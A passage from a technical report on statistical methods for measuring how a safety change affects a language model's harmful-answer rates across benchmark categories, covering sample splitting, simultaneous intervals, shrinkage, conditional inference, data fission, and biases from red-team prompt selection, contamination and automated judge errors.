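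*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) describes 313 prompts in six categories, with at least 50 in each, so no category can have more than 63. SORRY-Bench divides its 440 base instructions evenly among 44 categories. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) shows that HarmBench is less even, counting 398 usable text prompts in HarmBench's seven subject categories, from 100 on copyright to 25 on harassment and 22 on general harm.

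The table shows how many prompts a half-and-half split leaves for estimation, and the smallest effect the developer would then detect 80% of the time. The calculation assumes independent prompts, one response from each model and a variance of 0.32.

| Benchmark | Prompts per category | Estimation prompts | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22–100 | 11–50 | 22–48 points |
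| StrongREJECT | 50–63 | 25–31 | 28–32 points |
| Ten categories of 30 | 30 | 15 | 41 points |
| SORRY-Bench | 10 | 5 | none |

No category in these benchmarks has the 250 prompts needed to detect a 10-point effect, even without splitting. Four HarmBench categories have at least 63 prompts before the split, but none do afterwards. With a harmful rate of 20%, only HarmBench's copyright category leaves the 39 estimation prompts needed to detect a change that eliminates all harmful answers. With five estimation prompts per category, SORRY-Bench can't give a significant result whatever the models do.

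On some other datasets, models give few harmful answers for a safety change to remove. Stewart and colleagues examined the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests that includes HarmBench. On three of its other datasets, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%.

A developer can make the groups larger by merging categories before running the models. Combining SORRY-Bench's 44 categories into four broad groups would leave 55 estimation prompts in each, close to the 63 required for a 20-point effect. Merging loses the detail that the benchmark's designers wanted, and a change that helped on only a few of the original categories might not show up in a group's average. Alternatively, the developer can keep the small categories and use data from the others when estimating the effect in each one.

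## Methods that measure every category on all the prompts

If the categories are preset, the developer doesn't have to hold any prompts back. They can estimate the effect in every category from all 300 prompts, then adjust the results to account for someone picking out the most striking one. Some adjustments widen the intervals, some pull the estimates toward their average, and some correct directly for how the developer chose that result.

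### Simultaneous intervals

With ordinary 95% intervals for ten independent categories, at least one interval misses the true effect about 40% of the time. *Simultaneous intervals* are wide enough that all of them contain their true effects 95% of the time. The developer can pick any category, for any reason, and its interval will still contain its true effect at least 95% of the time.

The simplest version is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the categories. With ten categories, each interval can miss only 0.5% of the time, so it extends 2.81 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. In the running example that is about ±29 points, the same width that a half-and-half split gives for one category. But the developer gets an interval of that width for all ten categories, and chooses among them using all the prompts instead of half.

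Splitting the prompts in half multiplies the width of an interval by $\sqrt{2}$ however many groups the developer considered, whereas Bonferroni intervals get wider with every candidate group. The table assumes 30 prompts in each group.

| Candidate groups | Bonferroni, all prompts | Half split, one group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±27 points | ±29 points |
| 10 | ±29 points | ±29 points |
| 100 | ±36 points | ±29 points |
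| 1,000 | ±42 points | ±29 points |

Bonferroni gives narrower confidence intervals than splitting when there are fewer than about nine categories, but clearly wider ones when there are hundreds of candidates. Unlike splitting, Bonferroni also requires the developer to list every group before seeing any results.

Simultaneous intervals do not change the estimates. In the running example, the best category still shows a gain of about 16 points on average, which will mislead a reader who ignores the interval.

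The correction also depends on the far tails of the distribution, where the normal approximation is least accurate. An exact test avoids the approximation, but with ten categories the correction still requires a p-value below 0.005. A category then needs nine changed outcomes, all in the same direction, compared with six for a single test. If the safety change eliminated harmful answers in a 30-prompt category, the exact test would detect this about 13% of the time. A half split would detect it only about 3% of the time, because it picks the right category 45% of the time and then detects the effect in 6% of those cases.

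### Overlapping groups

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the groups overlap, because their errors tend to be correlated. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, note that it can be conservative with many comparisons.

A sharper correction looks at the largest standardized error across all the groups and finds how large it tends to be. Zhang and colleagues do this for language models tuned with different budgets, using a method called the multiplier bootstrap. For overlapping groups of prompts, the steps would be:

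1. Draw a random number $\zeta_i$ from a standard normal distribution for each prompt.
2. For each group $G$, calculate $\frac{1}{n_G}\sum_{i \in G}\zeta_i\,(D_i - \bar{D}_G)$ and divide it by the group's standard error.
3. Record the largest absolute value across the groups.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and use the 95th percentile in place of 1.96.

Each prompt keeps the same $\zeta_i$ in every group it belongs to, so groups with many prompts in common get similar simulated errors. If the prompts come in families, all the prompts in a family should share one random number.

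The intervals narrow only modestly unless the overlap is large. If ten groups of 30 prompts share the same 15 prompts, their estimates have a correlation of 0.5, and the intervals narrow from ±29 points to about ±28. If they share 27, the intervals narrow to about ±25.

The same idea extends to groups defined by a continuous score. *Valid Data‐Driven Subgroup Selection With Uniform Guarantees in Clinical Trials* describes a method from Wan and colleagues. The method fits a regression of the outcome on patients' characteristics and draws a confidence band around it that holds for every combination of characteristics at once. A researcher can then select every kind of patient for whom the lower edge of the band is above a chosen threshold. The guarantee depends on the regression having the right form, which is hard to check with 300 prompts.

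### Shrinkage

Shrinkage changes the estimates as well as the intervals, by pulling each category toward what the other categories suggest. Survey statisticians developed it for *small area estimation*, where a national survey has only a few respondents in each town. The standard version is the Fay–Herriot model, published in 1979 for estimating incomes in small places. It has two parts:

$$\hat{\tau}_g \mid \tau_g \sim N(\tau_g,\, d_g), \qquad \tau_g \sim N(\mu_g,\, \sigma^2).$$

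The first part treats the estimate for category $g$ as the true effect plus normal noise with a known variance $d_g$. The second treats the true effects as draws from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Its center $\mu_g$ can be the same for every category or come from a regression on features of the category. Putting the two together gives the shrunken estimate

$$\gamma_g\,\hat{\tau}_g + (1-\gamma_g)\,\mu_g, \qquad \gamma_g = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_g}.$$

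Suppose true effects vary between categories with a standard deviation of 5 points around zero. A 30-prompt category has a standard error of 10.3 points, so $\gamma_g = 25/(25 + 107) = 0.19$. Multiplying the category's estimate by this factor turns a gain of 16 points into 3. The factor is 0.41 for a 90-prompt category and 0.03 for a four-prompt category. Small categories therefore no longer dominate the top and bottom of the ranking.

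If the model is right, the shrunken estimate needs no further correction for selection, because it is already the average true effect among categories with that estimate, and knowing that the category ranked first doesn't change that average. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, point out that this holds only on average over the assumed distribution of true effects. When they simulated data on economic opportunity in neighborhoods of the 50 largest US commuting zones, shrinkage that assumed a normal distribution reduced the winner's curse but didn't remove it. The resulting intervals contained the true value from 1% to over 80% of the time, depending on the zone, and tended to contain it less often where the normal distribution fit poorly.

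A normal distribution of effects is a questionable assumption for safety training, because a change could easily leave nine categories alone and badly damage the tenth. Suppose the tenth has four prompts and the change raises its harmful rate by 30 points. The unadjusted estimate averages −30, but the shrunken estimate averages about −1, with an interval from roughly −10 to 9. The team responsible for that category would conclude that little had changed. The interval is narrow because the assumed distribution gives a 30-point effect almost no probability, and four prompts are too little data to outweigh that assumption. Shrinkage lowers the average error over all categories, so it suits someone who wants an accurate overall picture, but it can mislead someone looking for a single serious regression.

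The developer also has to estimate $\sigma$, which is difficult with ten noisy categories. A simple method estimates $\sigma^2$ by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the ten estimates. If the true standard deviation is 5 points, the result is negative about 40% of the time. In those cases, the developer would set $\sigma$ to zero and shrink every category's estimate completely to the average.

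Treating $d_g$ as known also causes a problem when the estimated variance is zero. In the running example, this happens about 21% of the time in a four-prompt category, because all four paired differences are zero. Then $\gamma_g = 1$, and the model treats an estimate from four prompts as exact. Calculating one variance from all the categories and dividing it by each category's size avoids this, provided the paired differences vary by similar amounts across categories.

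### Prediction-powered smoothing

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, combine shrinkage with predictions. They assume that grading every answer is too expensive, so the evaluator grades a random sample but has a cheap prediction for every question, such as an automated judge's score. Their method has two stages. The first adjusts each category's average grade $\bar{y}_g$ for how the sampled questions differ from the rest:

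$$\bar{y}_g + \hat{\lambda}\left(\bar{f}_g^{\text{ all}} - \bar{f}_g^{\text{ sample}}\right).$$

Here $\bar{f}_g$ is the average prediction, over either all the questions in the category or only the sampled ones, and $\hat{\lambda}$ is a slope estimated by regression. If the sample is predicted to be easier than the rest of the category, the estimate falls. If the predictions are useless, $\hat{\lambda}$ is close to zero and the estimate barely changes. The second stage puts these adjusted averages into the Fay–Herriot model, using each category's average prediction to help set $\mu_g$. An extended version also uses the benchmark's hierarchy, so that each category's estimate draws most on the categories closest to it in the hierarchy.

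The team tested the method on two datasets where every grade was available, so they could compare estimates from a 10% sample with the truth. The first had 9,324 questions in 34 task types, answered by Microsoft's phi-4 model. A sample contained about 27 questions per task type, close to the 30 prompts per category in the running example, and the team used each question's historical difficulty as the prediction. The second had 68,371 chatbot responses in 63 categories, which users had rated from 1 to 100 for satisfaction. A sample contained about 108 ratings per category, and the team used an automated judge's score with some features of the response for the predictions. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) over 100 samples.

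| Method | phi-4's accuracy (points) | User satisfaction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| First stage only | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Both stages | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Both stages, with hierarchy | 5.9 | 1.7 |

Coverage was between 93% and 96% for all these methods, close to the intended 95%. In the quarter of satisfaction categories with the least precise sample averages, the intervals from both stages were about half as wide as those from the sample average.

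Most of the gain came from the predictions. Pooling the categories without predictions reduced the error for phi-4 only from 8.2 points to 8.0, probably because accuracy differs so much between task types that the overall average does little to improve the estimate for any one category. Pooling alone may reduce the error more for paired differences if the safety change has similar effects across categories, which makes $\sigma$ small.

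The best smoothing method differed between the datasets, so Kawano and colleagues also developed a cross-validation score for choosing one. Held-out sample averages are themselves noisy, so comparing each method's estimates with them overstated the chosen method's error fourfold on the satisfaction data. Correcting for that noise reduced the overstatement to 7%.

These results are about performance levels, such as phi-4's accuracy on algebra. A developer studying a safety change would have to adapt the methods in several ways, including using the paired difference between the two models on each prompt as the outcome. Smoothing each model's harmful rate separately and then subtracting would lose the benefit of pairing, and could shrink the two rates by different amounts.

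The prediction also has to change, because historical difficulty helps predict whether a model fails, but much of its effect cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. A better predictor might be the difference between a cheap judge's scores for the two models on each of several thousand prompts, with humans grading the responses to 300 of them.

Kawano and colleagues' variance formula also needs replacing. It treats each grade as fixed, so the only noise comes from which questions are sampled, and the variance is zero once the evaluator has graded every question. When a developer has graded all 300 prompts, the estimates still have noise from the models' answers, and also from the choice of prompts if the target is the wider population of prompts.

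Finally, the method requires a random sample in which every question had a known chance of selection, and red-team prompts are rarely chosen that way. When the team sampled user-rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, the bias persisted as the sample grew, and coverage fell well below 95%. The reported coverage is also an average over all the categories, and coverage for the top-ranked category could be lower.

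### Models for yes-or-no scores

Other versions of shrinkage don't need a normal approximation for the scores. Longjohn and colleagues model the number of correct answers on each task as binomial and the tasks' success rates as draws from a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. They also mention a version for outcomes with more than two values, which would suit paired differences of 1, 0 and −1.

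Their simulation unintentionally shows how much the starting assumptions can affect the result. Model B is truly better than model A on a task with 200 questions and equal to it on two much larger tasks. An ordinary bootstrap interval for the average difference includes zero, while the Bayesian interval correctly favors B. But the starting assumptions already gave B an advantage of about 2.5 points, with as much weight as 4,000 questions. Under those assumptions, the Bayesian interval would exclude zero even if the two models had tied on all three tasks.

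*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) instead estimates the distribution from the data, and allows a mixture of several beta distributions. From five attempts per task, they predicted two measures of success over 60 attempts. Their average error was between 1.4 and 6.6 points on three collections of tasks, compared with 13 to 15 points when they used each task's raw success rate. The method could help predict how often a persistent attacker would succeed, but it evaluates one model at a time. Direct estimates were also more accurate once there were as many attempts as the prediction covered.

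### Conditional inference on the winner

Another approach uses all the prompts and interprets the best category's estimate given that the category was chosen for having the highest one. Suppose the best category shows a gain of 16 points and the runner-up 10, both with a standard error of 10.3. If the best category had come out below 10, the developer would have picked a different one. Given that it was picked, its estimate therefore follows a normal distribution with everything below 10 cut off, called a truncated normal distribution.

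For any possible true effect $\tau$, the developer can calculate how surprising an estimate of 16 would be under that distribution:

$$p(\tau) = \frac{\Pr\left(Z > \frac{16-\tau}{10.3}\right)}{\Pr\left(Z > \frac{10-\tau}{10.3}\right)},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal draw. The 95% interval contains every $\tau$ for which $p(\tau)$ lies between 0.025 and 0.975. The value at which $p(\tau) = 0.5$ is an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and here it is about 7 points. The table compares the interval with the others for the same result.

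| Method | Estimate (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 | −4 to 36 |
| Bonferroni, ten categories | 16 | −13 to 45 |
| Shrinkage, with $\sigma = 5$ | 3 | −6 to 12 |
| Conditional | 7 | −51 to 35 |

The conditional interval is so wide because a category with a very negative true effect would also have an estimate just above the cutoff on the rare occasions when it won. If one more improved answer had raised the runner-up from 10 points to 13, the lower end would have fallen below −100, the worst possible effect. The correction almost disappears when there is a clear winner. For a winner at 40 points and a runner-up at 10, the conditional interval is 19 to 60 and the uncorrected one is 20 to 60.

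Andrews and colleagues examined JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but researchers found no benefit when its program was copied at 12 other sites. The conditional correction changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3, because the site was so far ahead of the others. The copies therefore probably failed for some reason other than the winner's curse, such as the original program's close links with local employers.

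The neighborhood data had no such clear winners. Conditional intervals for the selected neighborhoods averaged 21.5 percentile points wide, compared with 1.1 for uncorrected intervals. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a *hybrid* interval by default. It applies the conditional method on the assumption that the true effect lies inside a 99.5% simultaneous interval, so it can never be wider than that interval. Hybrid intervals for the neighborhoods averaged 3.6 points wide. In the example above, the hybrid interval runs from about −20 to 36.

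Researchers disagree about which interval to use because they disagree about what "95%" should mean. Bonferroni and hybrid intervals contain the winner's true effect 95% of the time on average over all the categories that might have won, while conditional intervals do so for each possible winner separately. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) argue for the second standard in *Inference conditional on selection*. They simulated one candidate with a true effect of four standard errors and others with none. Bonferroni intervals meant to have 90% coverage contained the winner's true effect 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. A developer who picked the wrong category would therefore also be more likely to get an interval that misses that category's true effect.

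*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows how the stricter standard can make improvements harder to detect. In its version of the conditional test, the developer divides the smallest p-value by the next smallest and compares the result with 0.05. In the example, the one-sided p-values are 0.061 and 0.166, so the ratio is about 0.36. The test can miss two real improvements if their p-values are similar. With p-values of 0.001 and 0.002 among ten categories, Bonferroni detects both improvements, but the conditional test detects neither because the ratio is 0.5. The conditional test can do better than a simultaneous one only if some of the other categories have p-values larger than chance would give, for example because the change made them worse.

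Developers may care more about the category where the change seems to have done the most harm. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the corrections to any rank, because estimates at the bottom of a table are too low for the same reason that those at the top are too high.

These methods work poorly on small sets of yes-or-no scores because the theory assumes normally distributed estimates with known variances. With 30 prompts, the average paired difference can only be a multiple of 3.3 points, and in the running example two or more categories tie for first place about 23% of the time. When they tie, the winner's estimate equals the cutoff, and the conditional method gives no finite interval.

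### A bootstrap for the best subgroup

Guo and He (2021), in *Inference on Selected Subgroups in Clinical Trials*, estimate the exaggeration by resampling. Their example is MONET1, a lung cancer trial in which a drug seemed promising for East Asian patients. The manufacturer ran a new trial for that group, but the trial failed to confirm the benefit.

Xu and colleagues' leaderboard correction allows for near-ties by drawing smaller samples. Guo and He instead move the trailing subgroups closer to the leader. With $n$ prompts, they add

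$$\left(1 - n^{\,r-0.5}\right)\left(\hat{\tau}_{\max} - \hat{\tau}_g\right)$$

to subgroup $g$'s average in each resample, where $\hat{\tau}_{\max}$ is the largest original estimate and $r$ is a number between 0 and 0.5. They then record how far the largest adjusted average exceeds $\hat{\tau}_{\max}$. The mean of these excesses is the estimated bias, which they subtract from the winner's estimate. The 95th percentile gives a lower confidence limit.

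In large samples the method works for any $r$ in that range, but with 300 prompts the choice matters. An $r$ of 0.1 closes 90% of each gap, while 0.4 closes only 43%. For a typical set of results in the running example, the best category's estimate of 16 points would fall to roughly 2 with the first setting and 7 with the second, when the true effect is zero. Guo and He suggest choosing $r$ by cross-validation, but 30 prompts per category is little data for that.

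The method also works for groups found by searching over a range of cutoffs, such as every possible prompt length, as long as the effect changes smoothly with the cutoff. The theory for preset groups assumes that their estimates are jointly close to normal, that the number of groups stays fixed, and that no group's share of the sample shrinks toward zero. The normal approximation is poor for a category with only four prompts. If all four paired differences are zero, for example, every resample also gives zero.

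A developer who later collects new prompts from the winning category can still use the old results. In *Inference with Combined Data from Subgroup Selection and Validation Phases*, Guo, Zhou and He use resampling to remove the selection bias from the first trial's results, then combine them with results from a follow-up trial of the selected group.

### Data fission

Sample splitting divides the prompts. Leiner and colleagues propose dividing the information in each number instead, in *Data fission* (2021). Suppose a category's estimate $\hat{\tau}_g$ is normal with a known standard error $s$. The developer draws random noise $\zeta$ with mean zero and variance $s^2/4$, then calculates

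$$A_g = \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{\tau}_g + \zeta, \qquad B_g = \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{\tau}_g - \zeta.$$

Both parts contain the same noise from the models' answers, but the added noise enters them with opposite signs and exactly cancels the correlation, so $A_g$ and $B_g$ are independent. The developer picks the category with the largest $A_g$ and reports $2B_g$ as its effect. This independent version is also called *data thinning*.

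In the running example, the resulting interval is ±29 points, the same as for a half split. Thinning is more useful when categories are uneven, because it always leaves exactly half of the information for measurement, while an ordinary split can put all four prompts from a small category in the same half. Neufeld and colleagues compared several methods on small regression trees grown from 200 cases. Thinning always gave finite intervals, but sample splitting sometimes gave an infinite one because it left a group with no cases to measure.

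Thinning uses $A_g$ only to choose the category, so it discards any information in $A_g$ beyond what determined that choice. *Randomized conditional inference* recovers this information by choosing the category from noisy data, then measuring the effect on all the data with a correction for the choice. In the simulations, it gave narrower intervals than splitting or thinning when the methods selected categories equally well. Each selection rule requires a new derivation, so the method doesn't work when an analyst chooses categories by reading responses and looking for patterns.

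Yes-or-no scores are also a problem here because, as Neufeld and colleagues note, a single yes-or-no outcome cannot be thinned into two independent parts that both carry information. A developer can thin a count of harmful answers from several attempts, but this amounts to splitting by response, which works only for the fixed-set target.

The more general form of fission lets the two parts depend on each other. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (2024) treats sample splitting as a case of the independent form, and shows that the dependent form can sometimes amount to independent fission with a wrong model. For yes-or-no scores, a developer could flip each harm score with probability 20%, choose a category from the flipped scores, and then analyze the original scores given the flipped ones. If the true harmful rate is 20%, half of the scores that appear harmful after flipping were harmful originally,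 compared with about 6% of the others. To recover the true rate from the scores, the developer would have to solve an equation that assumes every prompt in the category has the same chance of a harmful answer, which is unlikely for real prompts.

### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Claim it supports | Data used | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous intervals | Every listed category's effect lies in its interval | All prompts | Too wide with many candidates; invalid for groups added after seeing results |
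| Shrinkage | Estimates have a low average error across categories | All prompts, with small categories borrowing from the rest | Hides a large effect in one small category |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | Each category's performance level, or its effect if adapted to paired differences | A graded random sample, plus cheap predictions for every prompt | Prompts are not a random sample, or the predictions don't track the effect |
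| Conditional interval | The effect in the category that ranked first, whichever it was | All prompts, after allowing for the choice | Extremely wide when the top two are close |
| Hybrid interval | The effect in the top category, on average over possible winners | All prompts | Can be wrong too often when the wrong category wins |
| Best-subgroup bootstrap | A corrected estimate and lower limit for the top category | All prompts, resampled | Depends on a tuning parameter; unreliable with tiny categories |
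| Data fission | The effect in a category chosen from a noisy copy of the results | All prompts, with the information in each estimate divided | Needs normal estimates with known variance; a single yes-or-no score has no independent split |

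## Biases that remain after any split

Sample splitting, cross-fitting and the adjustments in the previous section all correct for choosing a group after the results came in. They can't correct for a choice made earlier, because it affects the prompts and harm scores in every fold.

### Prompts kept because they broke the old model

Many red-team sets start as a log of successful attacks. Suppose each attempt on the old model has a 20% chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the red team keeps only the prompts that worked. If the team retests the unchanged model on those prompts, its harmful rate will seem to fall from 100% to 20%. This is an example of *regression to the mean*, in which results chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time.

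Splitting the kept prompts doesn't remove the bias, because both halves show the same 80-point gain. Splitting can even seem to confirm a false subgroup effect. If the fraud prompts came from the attack log and the extremism prompts came from a written policy, only the fraud prompts have inflated scores. Every fold will then select fraud, and every held-out estimate will show the same false effect.

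Generating new responses from both models removes this error, as long as the developer counts success the same way for each. For example, a prompt that works on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates are often calculated differently, some from one attempt and others from the best of many.

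Even with new responses, the kept prompts still overrepresent the old model's weaknesses. Suppose each model has a weak half of all possible prompts, which it answers harmfully 40% of the time, and it never answers the other half harmfully. Both models then have an overall harmful rate of 20%. Suppose also that the two weak halves are unrelated. The kept prompts all come from the old model's weak half, so on new responses its harmful rate is 40% and the new model's is 20%. The 20-point improvement is correct for the fixed set, but the true effect across all possible prompts is zero.

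Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, reported early evidence of this problem on language and commonsense questions. They removed questions that were easy for one "adversary" model and tested 18 models on the rest. Stronger adversaries made the remaining questions harder for nearly all the models. But a model built on the same pretrained model as the adversary typically fell several places in the ranking, and no such model rose. They saw signs of the same effect in questions that people had written to fool a particular model, though they had only a few such datasets. The filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed, so a red-team set built this way may contain many borderline cases.

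Scoring a model on new outputs may remove most of the penalty for having been used to select the prompts. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) simulated panels of eight models and kept only the coding tasks that fewer than half of each panel solved. Being on the panel lowered a model's score by 4.05 points on the outputs used for filtering, but by only 1.24 points on new outputs for the same tasks in another prompt format. The penalty was larger with smaller panels, so it may be larger for a red-team set built against one model, which is like a panel of one.

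Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They gave the same safety training to 150 small models and collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each model, they used half of the responses to find the tenth of the prompts that broke it most often, then used the other half to measure its failure rate on those prompts, which removed regression to the mean. A model from a different pretraining run on the same data failed on those prompts about 7% less often. If the first model failed 90% of the time, that would look like a gain of about 6 points.

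When the two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their post-training examples, the gap was just 0.6%. A developer who applies new safety training to the same base model is closer to this case, so the bias may often be small. But the prompts came from public benchmarks, and attacks refined against one particular model could transfer less well. To treat both models equally, the developer can run the same search for attacks against each and merge the results.

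### Prompts used in training or tuning

A developer may train the new model to refuse some of the prompts that will later test it, because successful attacks are also useful training data. Suppose ten of the 30 fraud prompts were in the safety training, the new model refuses all ten, and its behavior on other fraud requests hasn't changed. If the old model's harmful rate was 20%, the estimated effect on fraud averages about 7 points. Random folds will usually all contain some of the ten prompts, so cross-fitting gives the same estimate.

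*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models that screen prompts for harm, using 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. One model, Qwen3Guard-8B, was 57.2 points less accurate on the new prompts than on the published ones. Contamination may explain part of the gap, but the new prompts also disguised their intent more, which would make them harder for any model.

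Checking for exact copies of training prompts is only a first step. *HARC* (2026), which presents a safety-training method, reports that the data for one of its comparison models overlapped with the test prompts in topic but not in exact wording. Chang and colleagues searched more broadly, for shared sequences of eight tokens (words or parts of words). A thorough check would remove every test prompt in the same family as a training prompt, because a model trained to refuse one version of a request may also recognize its paraphrases.

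Tuning can fit a model to the test set even if none of the prompts enter training. Releasing the version that scores best on the test set exaggerates the effect on the whole set. With ten equally safe versions and 300 prompts, one version's harmful rate has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the exaggeration averages about $1.54 \times 2.3 \approx 3.6$ points. The same false gain appears, on average, in both halves of any later split. Sampling new responses removes the luck in the answers, but the chosen version may also happen to suit these prompts unusually well, and ruling that out requires prompts that played no part in the tuning.

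### Judge errors that look like subgroup effects

A judge can make two kinds of error. Let $s$ be the probability that it marks a truly harmful response as harmful, and $f$ the probability that it marks a harmless one as harmful. If the true harmful rate is $\theta$, the observed rate averages

$$q = f + (s - f)\,\theta.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the equivalent formula for the share of correct answers.

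If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the additive $f$ term cancels in the paired difference, and the observed effect is $(s-f)$ times the true one. Categories with the same true effect can still look different if the judge's error rates vary between them. With $s = 0.90$ and $f = 0.05$, a true reduction of 10 points appears as 8.5. In a category where the judge catches only half of the harmful responses and $f$ is unchanged, the same reduction appears as 4.5.

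When the error rates differ between models, the judge can create an effect where there is none. In the running example, both models have a true harmful rate of 20% on every prompt. Suppose $s = 0.90$ and $f = 0.05$ throughout, except that the new model now explains its refusals of weapons requests in detail, and the judge wrongly flags 15% of its harmless responses in that category. The observed rates for weapons are

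$$0.05 + 0.85 \times 0.20 = 0.22 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.15 + 0.75 \times 0.20 = 0.30.$$

The judge's errors make the safety change seem to have raised the rate of harmful responses to weapons requests by 8 points. These errors are the same in every fold, so held-out prompts reproduce the result, and collecting more prompts makes it look more certain without correcting the errors.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found similar errors when they applied eight automated judges to the same responses from two Llama models. The table shows the share of responses that a human annotator and two of the judges labeled harmful.

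| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that the annotator marked as harmful, and 14 of those 16 were misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator considered harmless. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. If Llama 3 were the new model, the HarmBench classifier's results would therefore suggest a false improvement on misinformation, and OpenAI Moderation's would suggest a false deterioration on weapons. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the human labels came from a single person.

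Larger audits also find that a judge's accuracy depends on the model it is judging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four models. On responses to unmodified harmful requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. The audit covered only responses that a different judge had flagged, so these were probably harder to judge than average. Training can also change how easy a model is to judge. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models whose incoherent responses led to unreliable safety verdicts.

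### Correcting the judge with human labels

If people label some of the responses that the judge has scored, the developer can estimate $s$ and $f$ and rearrange the formula:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{q} - \hat{f}}{\hat{s} - \hat{f}}.$$

For the new model's weapons responses, this gives $(0.30 - 0.15)/(0.90 - 0.15) = 20\%$, which is correct. But the developer has to estimate the error rates separately for each model in each category. Using the judge's usual rates of 0.90 and 0.05 here would give 29%, and the false effect would be slightly larger than before the correction.

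The correction also adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, which for harmful rates is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses scored by the judge, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers that people labeled harmless and harmful. With 30 weapons responses from the new model and 50 human labels of each kind, the standard error of its harmful rate rises from 8.4 to 12.4 points. Finding 50 harmful responses would also require reading about 250 of that model's responses in that category. With only 30 prompts in a category, labeling all 60 responses from the two models by hand is easier than using the judge. The correction is more useful for evaluations with thousands of prompts.

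*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for when human labels are scarce. It estimates the harmful rate and the judge's two error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges suggested by the labels. It can also use separate error rates for different kinds of response, which in the team's experiments gave a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than the best competing method's. Shen and colleagues grouped responses by the judge's confidence, but a developer looking for subgroup effects would need to group them by model and category.

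### Variance from the choice of judge

A different judge, or the same judge with different instructions, would give different scores. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the average success rate of eight attacks on three models was 20.0%, 26.8% or 68.3%, depending on the evaluation procedure. An ordinary standard error assumes a fixed procedure, so it doesn't include this variation.

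Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the choice of judge as another source of variance. With $N$ prompts and $M$ judges, a simplified version of the formula for an average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt} \times \text{judge}}}{NM}.$$

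The middle term reflects how much judges differ in overall strictness, and it doesn't shrink as the developer adds prompts. In an analysis of 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance.

Messing also used 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model responses, to simulate evaluations of different sizes. The target was the average score across three judges and five versions of their instructions. With 2,000 comparisons, ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one version contained the target only 78% of the time. Coverage was better with 100 comparisons because the intervals were wider. More data narrowed the intervals but left them centered on that judge's average score.

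The 43.8% figure doesn't apply directly to a paired difference, because a judge's strictness mostly cancels out if it is the same for both models. A judge that is stricter with one model than the other biases the difference, and Messing notes that the framework doesn't capture this. If the estimated effect varied between judges with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error with one judge could never fall below 3 points, however many prompts the developer used. Averaging three judges would lower that limit to about 1.7 points. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the judges share, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges were nearly unanimous on some requests and still disagreed with the human labels.

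Repeated tuning makes the choice of judge matter more, because the developer may select versions that happen to suit the judge. Messing estimated how much a developer could gain on Chatbot Arena's rating scale by submitting 27 variants of a model and publishing only the best score. The expected gain was 56 points with one judge and one set of instructions, and 32 points with an average over three judges and five sets of instructions.

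### One checkpoint from each training method

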